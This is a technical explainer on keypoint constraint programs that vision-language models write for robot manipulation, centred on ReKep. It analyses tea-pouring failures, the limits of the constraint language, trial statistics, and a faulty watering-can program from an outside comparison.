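# Documented failures of keypoint constraint programs written by vision-language models for robots

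## How a vision-language model writes a robot's goal as functions of keypoints

A keypoint constraint program is a short piece of code that states a robot's task as geometric relations between a few points on the objects in front of it. For pouring tea, the program might require a point on the pot's spout to be 10 cm above a point at the cup's opening. In some robot systems, a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and returns text, writes this code from a camera image and a plain-English instruction. A numerical solver then searches for arm movements that satisfy the relations.

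One common older way to state a robot's goal is the relative pose, the position and orientation that one object should have with respect to another or to the robot's hand. Poses require a model of each object's shape beforehand, and a deformable object such as a shirt has no single pose. Keypoints are 3D points on visible surfaces, with no information beyond their coordinates, and they work for both rigid objects such as teapots and deformable ones such as sleeves. In earlier keypoint systems, however, a person had to mark new points for each task.

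ReKep, short for Relational Keypoint Constraints, uses pretrained models to do that work. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024) built the system at Stanford University and tested it on a wheeled one-arm robot and a fixed two-arm robot. Their paper, *ReKep*, includes the full prompt sent to the VLM. They also reviewed their failed trials by hand to estimate how often each component was at fault. Huang and colleagues (2025) published the conference version in the proceedings of the Conference on Robot Learning.

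### From camera image to numbered points

ReKep begins with one image from a camera that records colour and depth. The operators choose the camera with the best overall view, because every point the task will need must be visible in this first image. DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, produces a feature vector for each small patch of the image, and ReKep interpolates these vectors so that every pixel has one. The Segment Anything model divides the image into masks, roughly one per object or part.

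Within each mask, ReKep compresses the feature vectors to three dimensions, which removes detail about texture, and groups the pixels into five clusters with k-means. The centre of each cluster becomes a keypoint candidate, and the depth camera supplies its 3D position. ReKep discards candidates outside the robot's workspace, then merges those within about 8 cm of each other so that the numbers do not crowd the picture.

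The procedure places candidates by clustering pixels, without regard to which parts a task depends on. A spout gets a candidate only if its pixels happen to form a cluster, and the candidate sits near the middle of that cluster, which may not be the tip. The problem is worse for small objects. On a cup about 8 cm wide, the merging step may well leave only one point for the rim, wall and handle. Huang and colleagues nevertheless found that the procedure identifies a large share of the meaningful regions of objects, and that the masks are essential because without them points land on the background.

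ReKep draws the surviving candidates onto the image as numbers from 0 to K − 1. It sends GPT-4o, OpenAI's VLM at the time, the marked image, the instruction and the prompt, but no coordinates. The VLM returns Python functions that refer to the points by number, and the system fills in the measured positions each time it evaluates a function. The VLM therefore does not have to state 3D rotations or compute distances, which such models were poor at. However, it can refer to an unnumbered place only by arithmetic on the positions of numbered ones.

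### Constraints, stages and the solver

A constraint is a function f: ℝ^(K×3) → ℝ that takes the 3D positions of K keypoints and returns one number. The constraint holds when f(k) ≤ 0, where k is the array of positions. For example, "spout within 2 cm of the target" becomes the distance in metres between the spout and the target, minus 0.02. The function is stateless, meaning that its value depends only on where the points are at one moment, not on earlier positions, speed, contact or force.

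A single keypoint has no orientation. Two keypoints on the same rigid object define a direction, and three that do not lie on one line determine the object's full orientation. If the object has enough keypoints, the VLM can therefore use only subtraction and dot products to require a pot to tilt or a book to stand upright.

The VLM divides the task into stages. For each stage, it writes sub-goal constraints, which must hold at the end of the stage, and path constraints, which must hold throughout it. The solver first looks for a pose of the end-effector, the gripper at the end of the arm, that satisfies the stage's sub-goal constraints. It then looks for a path to that pose that satisfies the path constraints.

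On paper these are strict conditions, but in practice the solver treats a violation as a heavily weighted cost. In the code that Huang and colleagues released, the quantity that the solver minimises for an end-effector pose e has the form

J(e) = λ(e) + 200 · Σ max(0, f(k(e)))

where the sum runs over the constraints and k(e) is the predicted position of the keypoints once the gripper reaches e. The term λ(e) collects everything else: a penalty for coming near obstacles, one for poses that the arm can hardly reach, and a preference for poses close to the current one. A miss of 1 cm thus costs 2 units, while an awkward arm position can cost up to 20. The solver can end in a compromise that breaks a constraint, and the released code sends the arm there all the same. A wrongly written function raises no alarm either. It only moves the minimum to another place.

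To predict k(e), the solver assumes that the keypoints on the grasped object move rigidly with the gripper and that all others stay still. Cloth breaks this assumption, but the assumption only has to hold for about 0.1 seconds because the system solves the problem again about ten times a second with updated positions.

Those positions come from the point tracker. At the start, it averages the DINOv2 features of the surface within 2 cm of each keypoint, over all cameras, and stores the result as a reference. Twenty times a second, it finds the 100 pixels that best match the reference, discards the outliers and smooths the estimate over time. Because the tracker matches by appearance, it doesn't have the right pixels to match when a hand or an arm is in front of the spout.

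The robot moves to the next stage when its gripper is close enough to the pose the solver chose. This condition does not directly check the object. If a path constraint fails along the way, ReKep returns to an earlier stage whose path constraints still hold. Path constraints are therefore also the system's only way to detect that something has gone wrong between stages, and a stage without any cannot trigger a return to an earlier one.

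### The tea-pouring program

The prompt used by Huang and colleagues describes tea pouring as an example, without code. The program below writes that description as functions. The 10 cm and 5 cm values come from the prompt, while the tolerances and pouring angle are illustrative.

```python
# keypoints: 0 = pot handle, 1 = pot spout, 2 = cup opening
num_stages = 3

# Stage 1: grasp the teapot
def stage1_subgoal_constraint1(end_effector, keypoints):
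    return np.linalg.norm(end_effector - keypoints[0])

# Stage 2: align the spout with the cup
def stage2_subgoal_constraint1(end_effector, keypoints):
    target = keypoints[2] + np.array([0, 0, 0.10])
    return np.linalg.norm(keypoints[1] - target)

def stage2_path_constraint1(end_effector, keypoints):
    # upright: handle and spout level to within 2 cm
    return abs(keypoints[1][2] - keypoints[0][2]) - 0.02

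# Stage 3: pour
def stage3_subgoal_constraint1(end_effector, keypoints):
    target = keypoints[2] + np.array([0, 0, 0.05])
    return np.linalg.norm(keypoints[1] - target)

def stage3_subgoal_constraint2(end_effector, keypoints):
    # tilted: handle-to-spout line at least about 45 degrees down
    v = keypoints[1] - keypoints[0]
    return v[2] / np.linalg.norm(v) + 0.7

def stage3_path_constraint1(end_effector, keypoints):
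    # spout over the cup: less than 3 cm off horizontally
    return np.linalg.norm((keypoints[1] - keypoints[2])[:2]) - 0.03
```

In stage 1 the cost is the distance from the gripper to the handle. In practice a separate grasp detector, AnyGrasp, proposes grasps for the objects in view, and ReKep takes the one nearest to the chosen keypoint. Stage 2 moves the spout to a point 10 cm above the cup while keeping the pot level. Stage 3 lowers the spout to 5 cm and tips the pot, keeping the spout over the cup throughout. If somebody moves the cup during the pouring, the last function turns positive and the robot has to go back to an earlier stage. Huang and colleagues intend the robot to return to stage 2, where it levels the pot and lines it up with the cup again. With the program above, this happens only while the pot is still nearly level. Once the pot is well tilted, the tilt also breaks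 the path constraint of stage 2, so the robot goes back to stage 1, the grasp, which has no path constraints to break.

The VLM has to supply much here that the prompt leaves out. The example specifies a spout "tilted to pour liquid" but gives no angle. It also does not explain how to express "upright", and the version above assumes that this pot's handle and spout are level when it stands on the table. A function does not store past states, so it cannot compare the pot's current orientation with its starting one.

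### Prompt rules and the released code

The published prompt also contains a list of rules. They narrow what the VLM may write, although the definition of a constraint would allow more. Several of them matter for failures in particular tasks:

- The end-effector enters each function as a position, three numbers, without orientation. No function can require the gripper to approach from the side. The definition of f would permit several points on the gripper, which together would fix its orientation, but the prompt supplies one.
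- A grasping stage gets exactly one constraint, which ties the end-effector to one keypoint, and no path constraints.
- Functions for any other stage may not refer to the end-effector.
- The VLM should avoid "if" statements. It may still use any NumPy function, so a conditional requirement is awkward to write but possible.
- It should avoid path constraints on cloth and other deformable objects. Folding thus loses the check that would send the robot back a stage.
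- It need not think about collisions, which the solver handles separately.

The ban on mentioning the end-effector conflicts with the prompt's own tea example, which lists "robot is grasping the teapot" as a path constraint for the align stage. The program above omits this constraint because the ban makes it impossible to write, since the three keypoints have the same positions whether the gripper holds the pot or the pot rests on a stand at that height. In the released code, Huang and colleagues dropped the ban and gave the VLM a function that returns 0 while the gripper holds the object a given keypoint belongs to, and 1 otherwise. This function reads the gripper's state rather than the keypoints' positions, so the released version can express slightly more constraints than the one the paper defines.

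The code differs from the paper in other ways too. It runs one arm in OmniGibson, a household simulator, and includes one complete generated program, which drops a pen upright into a holder. Tea pouring is again described only in words.

| Component | Paper | Released code |
|---|---|---|
| Merging distance for candidates | 8 cm | 6 cm |
| Keypoint positions during the task | Tracker, from camera images | Simulator, exact |
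| Choice of grasp | AnyGrasp proposals | Cost that favours reaching from above |
| Costs in the sub-goal problem | Sub-goal constraints | Sub-goal and path constraints |
| Return to an earlier stage | Any path constraint above 0 | Any path constraint above 0.10 |
| Places without a mark | One line: the centre of several keypoints may serve | Longer advice on averaging, plus a rule for offsets from a point |

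Two of these differences change how a program behaves. In the paper's formulation, "keep the pot upright" is a path constraint, so the solver doesn't apply it when choosing the end pose of the align stage. Only the preference for nearby poses discourages a tilted end. The released code also applies the constraint to the end pose, but it has a looser threshold for going back. With the tea program above, the spout could drift 13 cm sideways from the cup before the released code went back, while the paper's algorithm would go back at 3 cm.

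Anyone who tests ReKep with the released code is therefore testing a variant of the system in the paper, with a different prompt and, on a real robot, their own tracker. Huang and colleagues also warn in the code's documentation that results depend on the VLM and the wording of the prompt. They advise users with a new kind of task to revise the prompt on a few trial tasks first.

### Kinds of failure and two tests

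When a robot spills tea from a pot, the spill looks much the same whatever caused it, but the fix depends on the cause. It is useful to distinguish four kinds of cause.

| Kind of failure | What went wrong | Example with the teapot |
|---|---|---|
| Keypoint error | The needed point was not among the candidates, lay in the wrong place, or lost out to a wrong one | No candidate on the spout, or the VLM uses the number on the lid in its place |
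| Constraint-writing error | The available points sufficed, but the VLM wrote the requirement wrongly or left it out | No function keeps the pot upright |
| Language limit | No function in the language can state the requirement, whichever keypoints one chooses | The gripper must squeeze the handle firmly |
| Execution failure | The program was right, but tracking, grasping, solving or control failed | An arm hides the spout and the tracker loses it |

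A prompt rule can also cause a failure that may look like a limit of the constraint language. The tea program lacked a grasp check, and Huang and colleagues fixed this in part by deleting a sentence from the prompt. Without that sentence, a function may refer to the end-effector, so it can at least require the gripper to stay near the handle.

Published reports seldom label their failures this way. Two tests help to sort them.

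The human-program test replaces the generated program with one a person wrote in the same language, and keeps the same cameras, tracker, solver and arm. An improvement suggests that the generated program had errors in its keypoints or constraints. Huang and colleagues ran this comparison on their main tasks, and the overall success rate rose from 44.3 to 68.6 per cent. The gain is an imperfect measure of the VLM's mistakes. A person may choose points that are easier to track, in which case part of the gain comes from better tracking. The human-written program can also correct faults in the step that proposes candidate keypoints, as well as the VLM's own.

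The remaining failures are harder to interpret. Some may not be execution failures, even though a person wrote the program, because the person had to use the same language and some requirements cannot be expressed in it. Suppose the pot slips out of the gripper. The motor may have failed to deliver the force that the controller ordered, which is an execution failure. Or the task may have needed a firmer grip than the default, which no function of point positions can specify. The table of success rates shows one failed trial in both cases. Telling them apart requires either a description of what happened or an argument about what the language can express.

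The same-points test provides that argument. It uses two situations, x and y, that have the same keypoint positions, k(x) = k(y), but only one of which meets the requirement. Then f(k(x)) = f(k(y)) for every function f, so any constraint on the keypoints holds in both situations or in neither. If such a pair exists, no program over those points can state the requirement, however many functions it includes.

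The upright constraint in the tea program fails this test because it uses only the handle and the spout. If the pot rolls a quarter-turn about the line joining them, both points stay where they were, but the tea runs out under the lid. No formula in those two points alone can distinguish the two orientations. In practice the robot may never roll the pot, since the solver favors poses close to the current one. The robot can therefore meet a requirement that the program doesn't state, which is one reason success rates understate how much the programs omit.

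A third keypoint, on the knob of the lid, would distinguish the two cases, because three points that do not lie on a line fix the pot's orientation. The knob is a visible surface, and the language accepts any such point. If the program lacks this point because the clustering step produced no candidate there, or because the merging step absorbed it into a neighbour, the failure is a keypoint error rather than a language limit. A finer clustering or a second camera angle would fix it without changing what a constraint is. To show a language limit, the same-points test has to succeed for every choice of points on the visible surfaces. A firm grip on a stiff handle meets this condition, because no surface point moves detectably on camera whether the robot squeezes with 5 newtons or 50. Pouring slowly also meets it. A slow and a fast pour can pass through the same positions in the same order,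 and since path constraints apply to each moment separately, they hold for both or for neither.

If successful and failed outcomes never share the same keypoint positions, some function of the keypoints can state the requirement, but it may be of little use. For example, a function that returns 0 for success and 1 for anything else is valid, but it gives the solver no information about which way to move. If success and failure differ by 2 mm at the keypoints and the tracker is off by a centimetre, the program can state the requirement but the robot can't meet it reliably, which counts as an execution failure.

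Findings about program errors may also go out of date sooner than findings about language limits, which do not depend on the model. GPT-4o was current in 2024, and Huang and colleagues already observed that newer models tend to need less detailed instructions, so an error in a program that GPT-4o wrote may not recur with a later model.

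## Pouring tea: the failures that ReKep's authors counted

In the 2024 trials of ReKep, the programs that GPT-4o generated for pouring tea succeeded in 3 of 10 trials and the human-written ones in 8 of 10, the widest gap among the seven tasks. Huang and colleagues ran the test with the wheeled robot at a kitchen counter. For each task they chose ten arrangements of the objects, spread over the workspace and within the arm's abilities. An operator set up one arrangement per trial, started the system and judged the outcome.

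The table below gives successes out of ten for the five tasks that involve no folding. The comparison system, VoxPoser, is earlier work by Huang and several of the same co-authors. Its language model writes code that scores regions of space for the gripper.

| Task | What counted as success | VoxPoser | Generated program | Human-written program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pour tea | Pot upright until the pour, then spout aligned and tilted over the cup | 0 | 3 | 8 |
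| Recycle can | Can in the recycling bin, whose narrow opening admits only upright cans | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Stow book | Book steady in a 15 cm gap on a shelf, with no bumps on the way in | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Tape box | Tape aligned with the seam | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| Pack shoes (two arms) | Both shoes in the box, not stacked, with no collision between the arms | 0 | 3 | 5 |

With the two folding tasks included, VoxPoser succeeded in 10 per cent of trials, while ReKep succeeded in 44.3 per cent with generated programs and 68.6 per cent with human-written ones. Taping, which Huang and colleagues list in the first version of their paper, has the smallest gap in the table. A person helped the robot with that task by squeezing the box, and the experimenters had unrolled the tape beforehand because unrolling it usually takes more force than the arm can apply.

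In a second set of trials, an operator moved an object by hand once per trial. ReKep is designed to recover from such disturbances by returning to an earlier stage, but tea pouring succeeded in only 2 of 10 trials with generated programs and 4 of 10 with human-written ones. Taping succeeded in 3 of 10 trials with generated programs and 5 of 10 with human-written ones.

Huang and colleagues also tested tea pouring in the OmniGibson simulator and compared ReKep with a neural network trained on 100 demonstrations. ReKep's success rate was 0.75 with object positions that appeared in the demonstrations, 0.68 with new positions and 0.72 with new objects. The network's rates were 0.93, 0.31 and 0.14. ReKep had not trained on the demonstrations, so the three conditions should be about equally hard for it. Over 100 trials, the differences between its three rates could be due to chance.

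The simulated rates are much closer to the 8 in 10 for human-written programs than to the 3 in 10 for generated ones. One possible reason is that tracking is easier in a simulator. The code that Huang and colleagues released needs no tracker there, but their paper does not state whether the simulated pouring test also ran without one, or how it scored a pour. The difference therefore can't show how much tracking errors lower the success rate on a real robot.

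### What ten trials can establish

Ten trials are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 7 to 65 per cent for 3 successes in 10, and 44 to 97 per cent for 8 in 10. If the two kinds of program were equally good at pouring tea, a gap of five or more successes would still occur about 7 per cent of the time (Fisher's exact test). For the disturbed trials, with 2 and 4 successes, a gap of two or more would occur 63 per cent of the time, so they provide almost no evidence about which kind of program copes better.

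The tea result also warrants caution because it is the largest of seven gaps, and the largest of several noisy measurements tends to be an overestimate.

The result pooled across all seven tasks is firmer. Human-written programs succeeded in 48 of 70 trials and generated ones in 31. If all trials were independent, chance would produce such a gap less than 1 per cent of the time. The human-written programs also did better in each task. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that the generated programs made ReKep fail considerably more often overall, but much less safe to conclude that they caused failures in half of all tea trials.

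The comparison also can't show whether bad keypoints or bad functions caused the failures, because the person supplied both. The main trials had no condition in which a person marked the points on the pot and cup and GPT-4o wrote the functions. If that version had poured as well as the fully human-written one, the fault would lie with the keypoints. Without that condition, the evidence on this question comes from the authors' own inspection of failed runs.

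### Which component failed

Huang and colleagues reviewed the failed trials by hand and estimated how likely each module was to cause an error, "accounting for their temporal dependencies in the pipeline". They give no formula, but the natural reading is that a module can only fail in trials that earlier modules have not spoiled. Suppose the keypoint step ruins 20 of 100 trials and the tracker ruins 18 of the remaining 80. The tracker causes fewer failures, but its error rate is 22.5 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for the keypoint step.

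By this estimate, the point tracker caused the most failures, because objects and arms frequently blocked the cameras' view. Keypoint proposal and the VLM also caused considerable portions of the failures. The solver caused fewer, which Huang and colleagues attribute to most problems having many acceptable solutions. For example, a pot can pour from any side of the cup. Segmentation, 3D reconstruction and the low-level controller caused few failures. The text gives no percentages for these modules.

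The ranking puts the tracker first, which seems at odds with the tea results, where a better program removed five of the seven failures. Part of the explanation may be which trials the review covered. Huang and colleagues say that they inspected the failures from the main experiments, which include both generated programs, which failed 39 times, and human-written ones, which failed 22 times. If the review pooled the two, more than a third of the failures came from trials in which GPT-4o did not write the program. Program errors should then make up a larger share of the fully automatic system's failures than the ranking suggests. The ranking also covers all the tasks together, so it may not hold for tea.

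Huang and colleagues name two common cases among the program errors. In one, the proposal step missed a keypoint that the task needed. In the other, the VLM referred to the wrong keypoint. They assign these to different modules, but this report counts both as keypoint errors, because a well-written function can still refer to the lid when it should refer to the spout. They do not list badly written functions among the common cases, although they concede in the first version of the paper that the generated constraints "are not always fully correct". Neither the paper nor the released code includes the programs from the failed tea trials, so nobody outside the team can check how often the functions themselves were wrong.

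The overview figure in that first version does sketch three tea constraints. One of them sets a target above the cup with the line `k[3][2] += 0.10`, which raises the cup's keypoint by 10 cm, and then measures the distance from the spout to that point. In Python this line changes the array itself. Unless the system gives every function a fresh copy, each evaluation raises the stored keypoint by another 10 cm, and the solver evaluates the function many times a second. The figure is a schematic and isn't evidence about any particular trial, but it illustrates how a faulty constraint can look correct to a reader and run without an error message.

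### Why pouring is hard to track

The robot holds the pot by its handle, so once the grasping stage ends, its fingers cover at least part of the area around the handle keypoint. The tea program in the previous section uses that keypoint twice, to keep the pot level on the way to the cup and to check the tilt during the pour.

ReKep's tracker follows each point separately, without using the fact that the handle and spout belong to one rigid object and must stay the same distance apart. It accepts matches with a similarity as low as 0.6, so when the gripper hides the original spot, the tracker may match the point to another part of the handle.

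If the handle and spout are 20 cm apart and the handle's estimated position is 3 cm too low, a level pot appears to tilt by almost 9 degrees. This breaks the tea program's path constraint for keeping the pot upright, which has a tolerance of 2 cm. The robot then returns to the grasping stage with the pot already in its hand. The program is correct and the pot is level, so this is an execution failure.

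The tracker smooths its output by averaging ten successive estimates, made at twenty per second, so the position it reports is roughly a quarter of a second old. If somebody slides the cup away at 20 cm per second during the pour, the system places the cup about 4 or 5 cm behind its true position until the cup stops.

It is unknown how often either effect caused a tea trial to fail. The 8 successes with human-written programs indicate that tracking was usually good enough when nobody disturbed the objects. A person can also avoid the problem by choosing points the gripper does not cover, such as the lid's knob.

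### A successful pour without any tea

The operator counted a tea-pouring trial as a success if the pot stayed upright until the pouring stage and, at the end, the spout was aligned with the cup's opening and tilted over it. The criterion did not cover the tea itself, so a trial could pass even if the pot was empty, the cup overflowed, or tea spilled at the start of the pour before the spout was correctly aligned.

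This criterion nearly restates the program, which also requires an upright pot, then an aligned and tilted spout. A rate of 8 in 10 therefore means that the robot usually reached the geometry that the program specified. The rate at which it would have served a proper cup of tea could be a good deal lower. Huang and colleagues say that automatic success criteria were hard to devise for such different tasks, and a geometric criterion is a fair choice for testing whether the solver can realise geometric relations.

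In their error analysis, Huang and colleagues looked for causes only in trials that had failed the criterion, and they assigned those failures to modules. If neither the program nor the criterion requires a certain amount of tea, pouring the wrong amount is never counted as a failure. The breakdown therefore omits language limits of this kind, however often they actually occurred.

### Full and half-full pots

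The same-points test shows which pouring requirements the language cannot express. If an opaque teapot sits in the same place on the counter, its visible points have the same positions whether it is full or empty. Every constraint function therefore returns the same value in both cases, so no program can require that the pot contain enough tea.

The amount that leaves the pot raises the same difficulty. Take a straight-sided pot with an inner radius R of 6 cm, whose spout ends at a height H of 10 cm above the base and a distance d of 10 cm from the pot's central axis. If the robot tilts it slowly to an angle θ, tea runs out until the surface is level with the end of the spout. As long as the tea still covers the base, the volume left in the pot is

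V(θ) = πR² · (H − d · tan θ)

When filled to 9 cm, this pot holds about a litre and begins to pour at a tilt of 6 degrees. When filled to 5 cm, it begins to pour at 27 degrees. At 20 degrees, the fuller pot has released about 300 ml, more than many cups hold, while the other has released nothing. To pour only 200 ml, the robot would have to stop at about 15 degrees with the fuller pot and 34 degrees with the other. No function of the keypoints can determine which angle is right, because the keypoints on the pot and cup are in the same places at a given tilt however full the pot is.

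One visible surface does differ, that of the tea in the cup. A keypoint can be any point on a visible surface, so a function could in principle require a point on the tea to lie 1 cm below the rim. ReKep cannot obtain such a point because it takes all its candidates from the first image, in which the cup is still empty. By the definitions used here, the missing fill level is therefore a keypoint error for an open cup, but a language limit for a flask or an opaque bottle, where the liquid stays out of sight. The amount left in the teapot is a language limit in every case.

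A keypoint on the surface of the tea would be of limited use anyway. In a cup 8 cm wide, a 1 cm error in the height of the surface changes the estimated volume by about 50 ml. The two cameras stand to either side of the robot, and the rim may block their view of the tea.

### Slow pours and long pours

Pouring speed, identified earlier as a limit of the constraint language, depends in practice on the controller. Huang and colleagues describe one that moves the gripper towards its target twenty times a second, in steps of at most 5 mm and 1 degree. If the robot takes every step on time, it turns the pot at 20 degrees per second and reaches 45 degrees in a little over two seconds, regardless of how much liquid the pot holds or how thick the liquid is.

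A constraint program also cannot set how long a pour lasts. Its functions receive positions but not time, and the positions are the same whether the pot stays tilted for two seconds or ten. ReKep leaves a stage as soon as the gripper is close to its target pose, so a program cannot make the robot hold the tilt. Splitting the tilt into many small stages sets the order of the angles but not their duration, because each stage still ends when the gripper nears its target.

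The prompt's tea example ends with pouring, so the pot is never set down again, and the success criterion requires the spout to be tilted at the end. If the litre pot described above stayed at 45 degrees, it would keep pouring until about 870 ml had run out. The language allows a fourth stage that levels the pot, but it cannot express when that stage should begin.

### How far tilt and uprightness can stand in for tea

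One defence of the design is that people seldom need to state millilitres either. If someone puts one cup's worth of tea in the pot, the robot only has to tip it far enough over the cup to pour the right amount. The same holds for emptying any container into a larger one, such as a glass of water into a pan. Keeping the pot level is also a sensible substitute for "do not spill", which the language cannot state directly for an opaque pot. Huang and colleagues make a similar argument about rotation in the first version of their paper, where they say that several orientations work for pouring and that the right relation between spout and handle can be enough.

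The reply is good for such tasks. The VLM can specify a tilt angle and the solver can reach it, and a robot that can't sense the liquid level may have no better target.

The substitutes fail when the pot holds more than the cup, as a teapot for several people normally does, because the angle is then right for only one fill level. A person who knows that level can write the correct angle into the program, but GPT-4o receives only an instruction and an image, and the image doesn't show how full the opaque pot is.

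How upright the pot must stay also depends on how full it is. The tea program lets the handle and spout differ in height by 2 cm. If they are 20 cm apart, that permits almost 6 degrees of tilt, at which the litre pot is already starting to drip. The released code has a looser threshold for sending the robot back a stage. If the constraint function returns the plain height difference in metres, the pot could lean 30 degrees before the robot went back, although the solver penalizes any tilt when it plans the movement.

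Keeping the keypoints level does not guarantee that the tea stays level, either. If the robot accelerates steadily at 1 metre per second squared, the surface of the tea tilts about 6 degrees from horizontal even though the pot stays upright.

The alignment constraint has a similar weakness, because poured tea moves forward as it falls. The prompt puts the spout 5 cm above the cup, and tea takes a tenth of a second to fall that far. If it leaves the spout horizontally at half a metre per second, it lands 5 cm ahead of the spout, outside a cup with a radius of 4 cm. A downward-pointing spout shortens this distance. A person would see the stream overshoot and pull the pot back, but the path constraint keeps the spout over the centre of the cup.

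### What it would take to state speed and level

Programs written by a language model can specify speed. VoxPoser, for example, includes a velocity map that lets the model assign different speeds to different regions of space. Huang and colleagues switched it off for their comparison, saying that their tasks did not require it. That is correct under a criterion that doesn't cover how the tea flows.

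A small change would let ReKep control speed crudely. The VLM could return one extra number per stage, a limit on how far the controller turns the gripper in each step. With a limit of a quarter of a degree instead of one degree, tilting to 45 degrees would take about nine seconds instead of two.

A constraint on liquid level would take more work. Suppose the cup stands on a scale, and each constraint function receives the weight of the tea, w, in kilograms, along with the keypoints. The function 0.15 − w then drops to zero when the cup contains 150 ml. This is a modest change to the language, since it adds one input besides the keypoints, as the grasp check in the released code does.

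The rest of the system could not use the function without changes, however. The solver predicts how keypoints move with the gripper but not how the weight changes, so it would score every pose as equally far from 150 ml. It would need a model of how the amount of tea poured depends on tilt and time. Huang and colleagues mention learned or physics-based models as an option for dynamic tasks. The rule for changing stages would also have to change, so that the robot waited for the weight to reach its target instead of moving on once the gripper was in position.

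## Watering a plant, lifting a lid and placing a spatula: an outside test of ReKep

Another team, Patel, Mohan and colleagues (2025), ran ReKep on its own robot for *Robotic Manipulation by Imitating Generated Videos Without Physical Demonstrations* and compared it with the team's system, RIGVid, on four household tasks. On average ReKep succeeded in 50 per cent of trials and RIGVid in 85 per cent. The team also published a program that the VLM wrote for a failed ReKep run, so outsiders can check its functions line by line, which they cannot do for the failed tea trials.

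RIGVid, short for Robots Imitating Generated Videos, has a robot copy motion from a generated video instead of using constraint functions. A video model takes a picture of the scene and a command such as "pour water on the plant", and generates a clip of a hand doing the task. A VLM rejects clips that do not follow the command, and the system tries up to five times. Software then estimates the object's position and orientation in every frame, and the arm grasps the real object and repeats the motion.

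### Four scenes and one camera

Patel and colleagues used an xArm7 robot arm with a single fixed depth camera beside it. The camera viewed the watering can from the side and, for the lid task, the pot from above. A person judged each trial by the criteria below. The two right-hand columns give RIGVid's success rates over ten videos per task, first with unfiltered videos from the video model Kling v1.6 and then with videos the VLM had checked.

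| Task | What counted as success | RIGVid, unchecked videos | RIGVid, checked videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pour water on a plant | Spout above the plant at the end | 80% | 100% |
| Lift a pot lid | Lid no longer touching the pot | 60% | 80% |
| Place a spatula on a pan | Head of the spatula in the pan | 50% | 90% |
| Sweep trash | Trash touching the base of the dustpan | 20% | 70% |
| Average | | 52.5% | 85% |

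The pouring criterion is looser than the one Huang and colleagues used for tea. It does not require the can to tilt, so a robot that held an upright can over the plant would pass.

In their text, Patel and colleagues give only ReKep's average success rate, 50 per cent, and do not say how many trials they ran. If they ran ten per task, as they did for RIGVid, ReKep succeeded in 20 of 40 trials and RIGVid in 34 of 40. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large if the trials were independent, but they were not. The objects started in the same places in every trial of a task, so ReKep began from nearly the same image each time. If the lid's handle had no keypoint candidate in one trial, it probably had none in the next. The average therefore describes only four scenes, however many times the robot attempted each. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, used ten arrangements per task.

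RIGVid also had a 3D model of each object, which ReKep lacked. The team built each model from a short video they recorded of the object turning in front of the camera. RIGVid's tracker used the model to follow the whole object, while ReKep follows separate points.

The check on the videos mattered even more. Without it, RIGVid averaged 52.5 per cent, about the same as ReKep. ReKep, as Huang and colleagues describe it, has no such check and runs the program the VLM returns. Part of the 35-point gap may therefore come from RIGVid's chance to reject a bad first attempt, and a keypoint system could be given the same chance.

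### The watering-can program

The VLM divided the pouring task into a grasp, a carry and a pour. In its comments, it labelled point 1 as the can's handle, point 8 as the spout and point 15 as the centre of the plant. It labelled both point 7 and point 4 as the base of the can. The program uses the grasp check from Huang and colleagues' released code, so Patel and colleagues probably worked from that version.

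| Stage | Purpose according to the comment | When the function is actually met |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp, at the end | Gripper at the handle (1) | Gripper at point 1 |
| Carry, at the end | Spout (8) 10 cm above the plant (15) | Point 8 is 10 cm above point 15 |
| Carry, throughout | Can upright, spout no lower than the base (7) | Point 8 is no higher than point 7 |
| Pour, at the end | Spout 10 cm above the plant | Point 8 is 10 cm above point 15 |
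| Pour, at the end | Spout tilted below the base (4) | Point 8 is no higher than point 4 |
| Pour, throughout | Spout directly above the plant | Points 8 and 15 line up exactly, with no tolerance |

Two more functions, one each for the carry and the pour, check that the gripper still holds the can.

The function that should keep the can upright has the wrong sign. It returns `max(0, spout[2] - base[2])`, where `[2]` is a point's height. The result is positive, which counts as a violation, whenever the spout is higher than the base. If point 7 is on the base, a can standing normally on the table violates this constraint, and a can tipped far enough to pour satisfies it. Swapping the two heights would correct the function. This is a constraint-writing error, and the code contradicts the function's own comment regardless of where point 7 is.

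The code for the pour requires the spout (point 8) to be level with point 4 or lower, which can make the robot tip the can. Patel and colleagues describe the program differently in their text, saying that point 8 stays above point 7 during the carry and above point 4 during the pour, and that the second condition is there to induce tilting. That condition could not induce tilting, because an upright can already meets it. The VLM used the same formula to prevent tilting during the carry and to cause it during the pour, changing only the number of the base point.

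The faulty function's effect on the robot depends on the rest of the system. Suppose the spout is 15 cm higher than point 7 while the can stands upright, so the function returns 0.15. In the released code, which also applies path constraints to a stage's end pose, this adds a penalty of 30, more than the penalty for the most awkward arm position, so the solver would plan to tip the can on the way to the plant. But 0.15 is also above the code's threshold for going back a stage, and the only earlier stage is the grasp. The robot could then return to the grasp repeatedly without carrying the can anywhere.

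Patel and colleagues report that the run failed but do not describe how. Under their criterion, a robot that tipped the can early and emptied it over the table would still have passed if it finished with the spout above the plant. So the spout presumably never reached the plant, either because the robot kept returning to the grasp or because point 8 or point 15 was in the wrong place.

The pouring function has the right sign, but the tilt it produces depends on where point 4 is. The function is satisfied once the spout is level with that point, and it doesn't make the solver tip the can any further. A point at the back of the base might be 15 cm below the spout and 30 cm behind it, in which case the can has to tilt 27 degrees. For a point at the front of the base, only 12 cm behind the spout, the angle is 51 degrees. For a point halfway up the back of the can, 7 cm below the spout, it is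 13 degrees. If the point is higher than the spout, the can doesn't have to tilt.

The comments do not show which of these cases applies, because the VLM wrote them from the numbered image and could have called point 4 the base even if the number lay elsewhere on the can. Patel and colleagues attribute most of ReKep's failures to inaccurate keypoints, and the watering can may well have had that problem. But even if every point had been where the comments place it, the program would still have penalised an upright can during the carry.

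Evaluating the constraint function at the starting positions could have caught this mistake before the arm moved. The can stands upright in the first image, so any function meant to keep it upright should return zero or less for those positions. This one would have returned about 0.15 in the example above. The check would not work for every path constraint, since some hold only after an earlier stage has moved the object, but it needs no new model and takes almost no time.

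### How a misplaced point changes an angle

A misplaced keypoint shifts a position target as far as the keypoint is off. The same error changes an angle more when the keypoints that define the angle are close together.

Suppose two points on a can are meant to be 15 cm apart, and a correct program pours by making the line between them level. If one point is misplaced by 4 cm at right angles to that line, the marked line is off by arctan(4/15), or about 15 degrees. The solver levels the marked line, so the can tilts about 15 degrees too little or too much.

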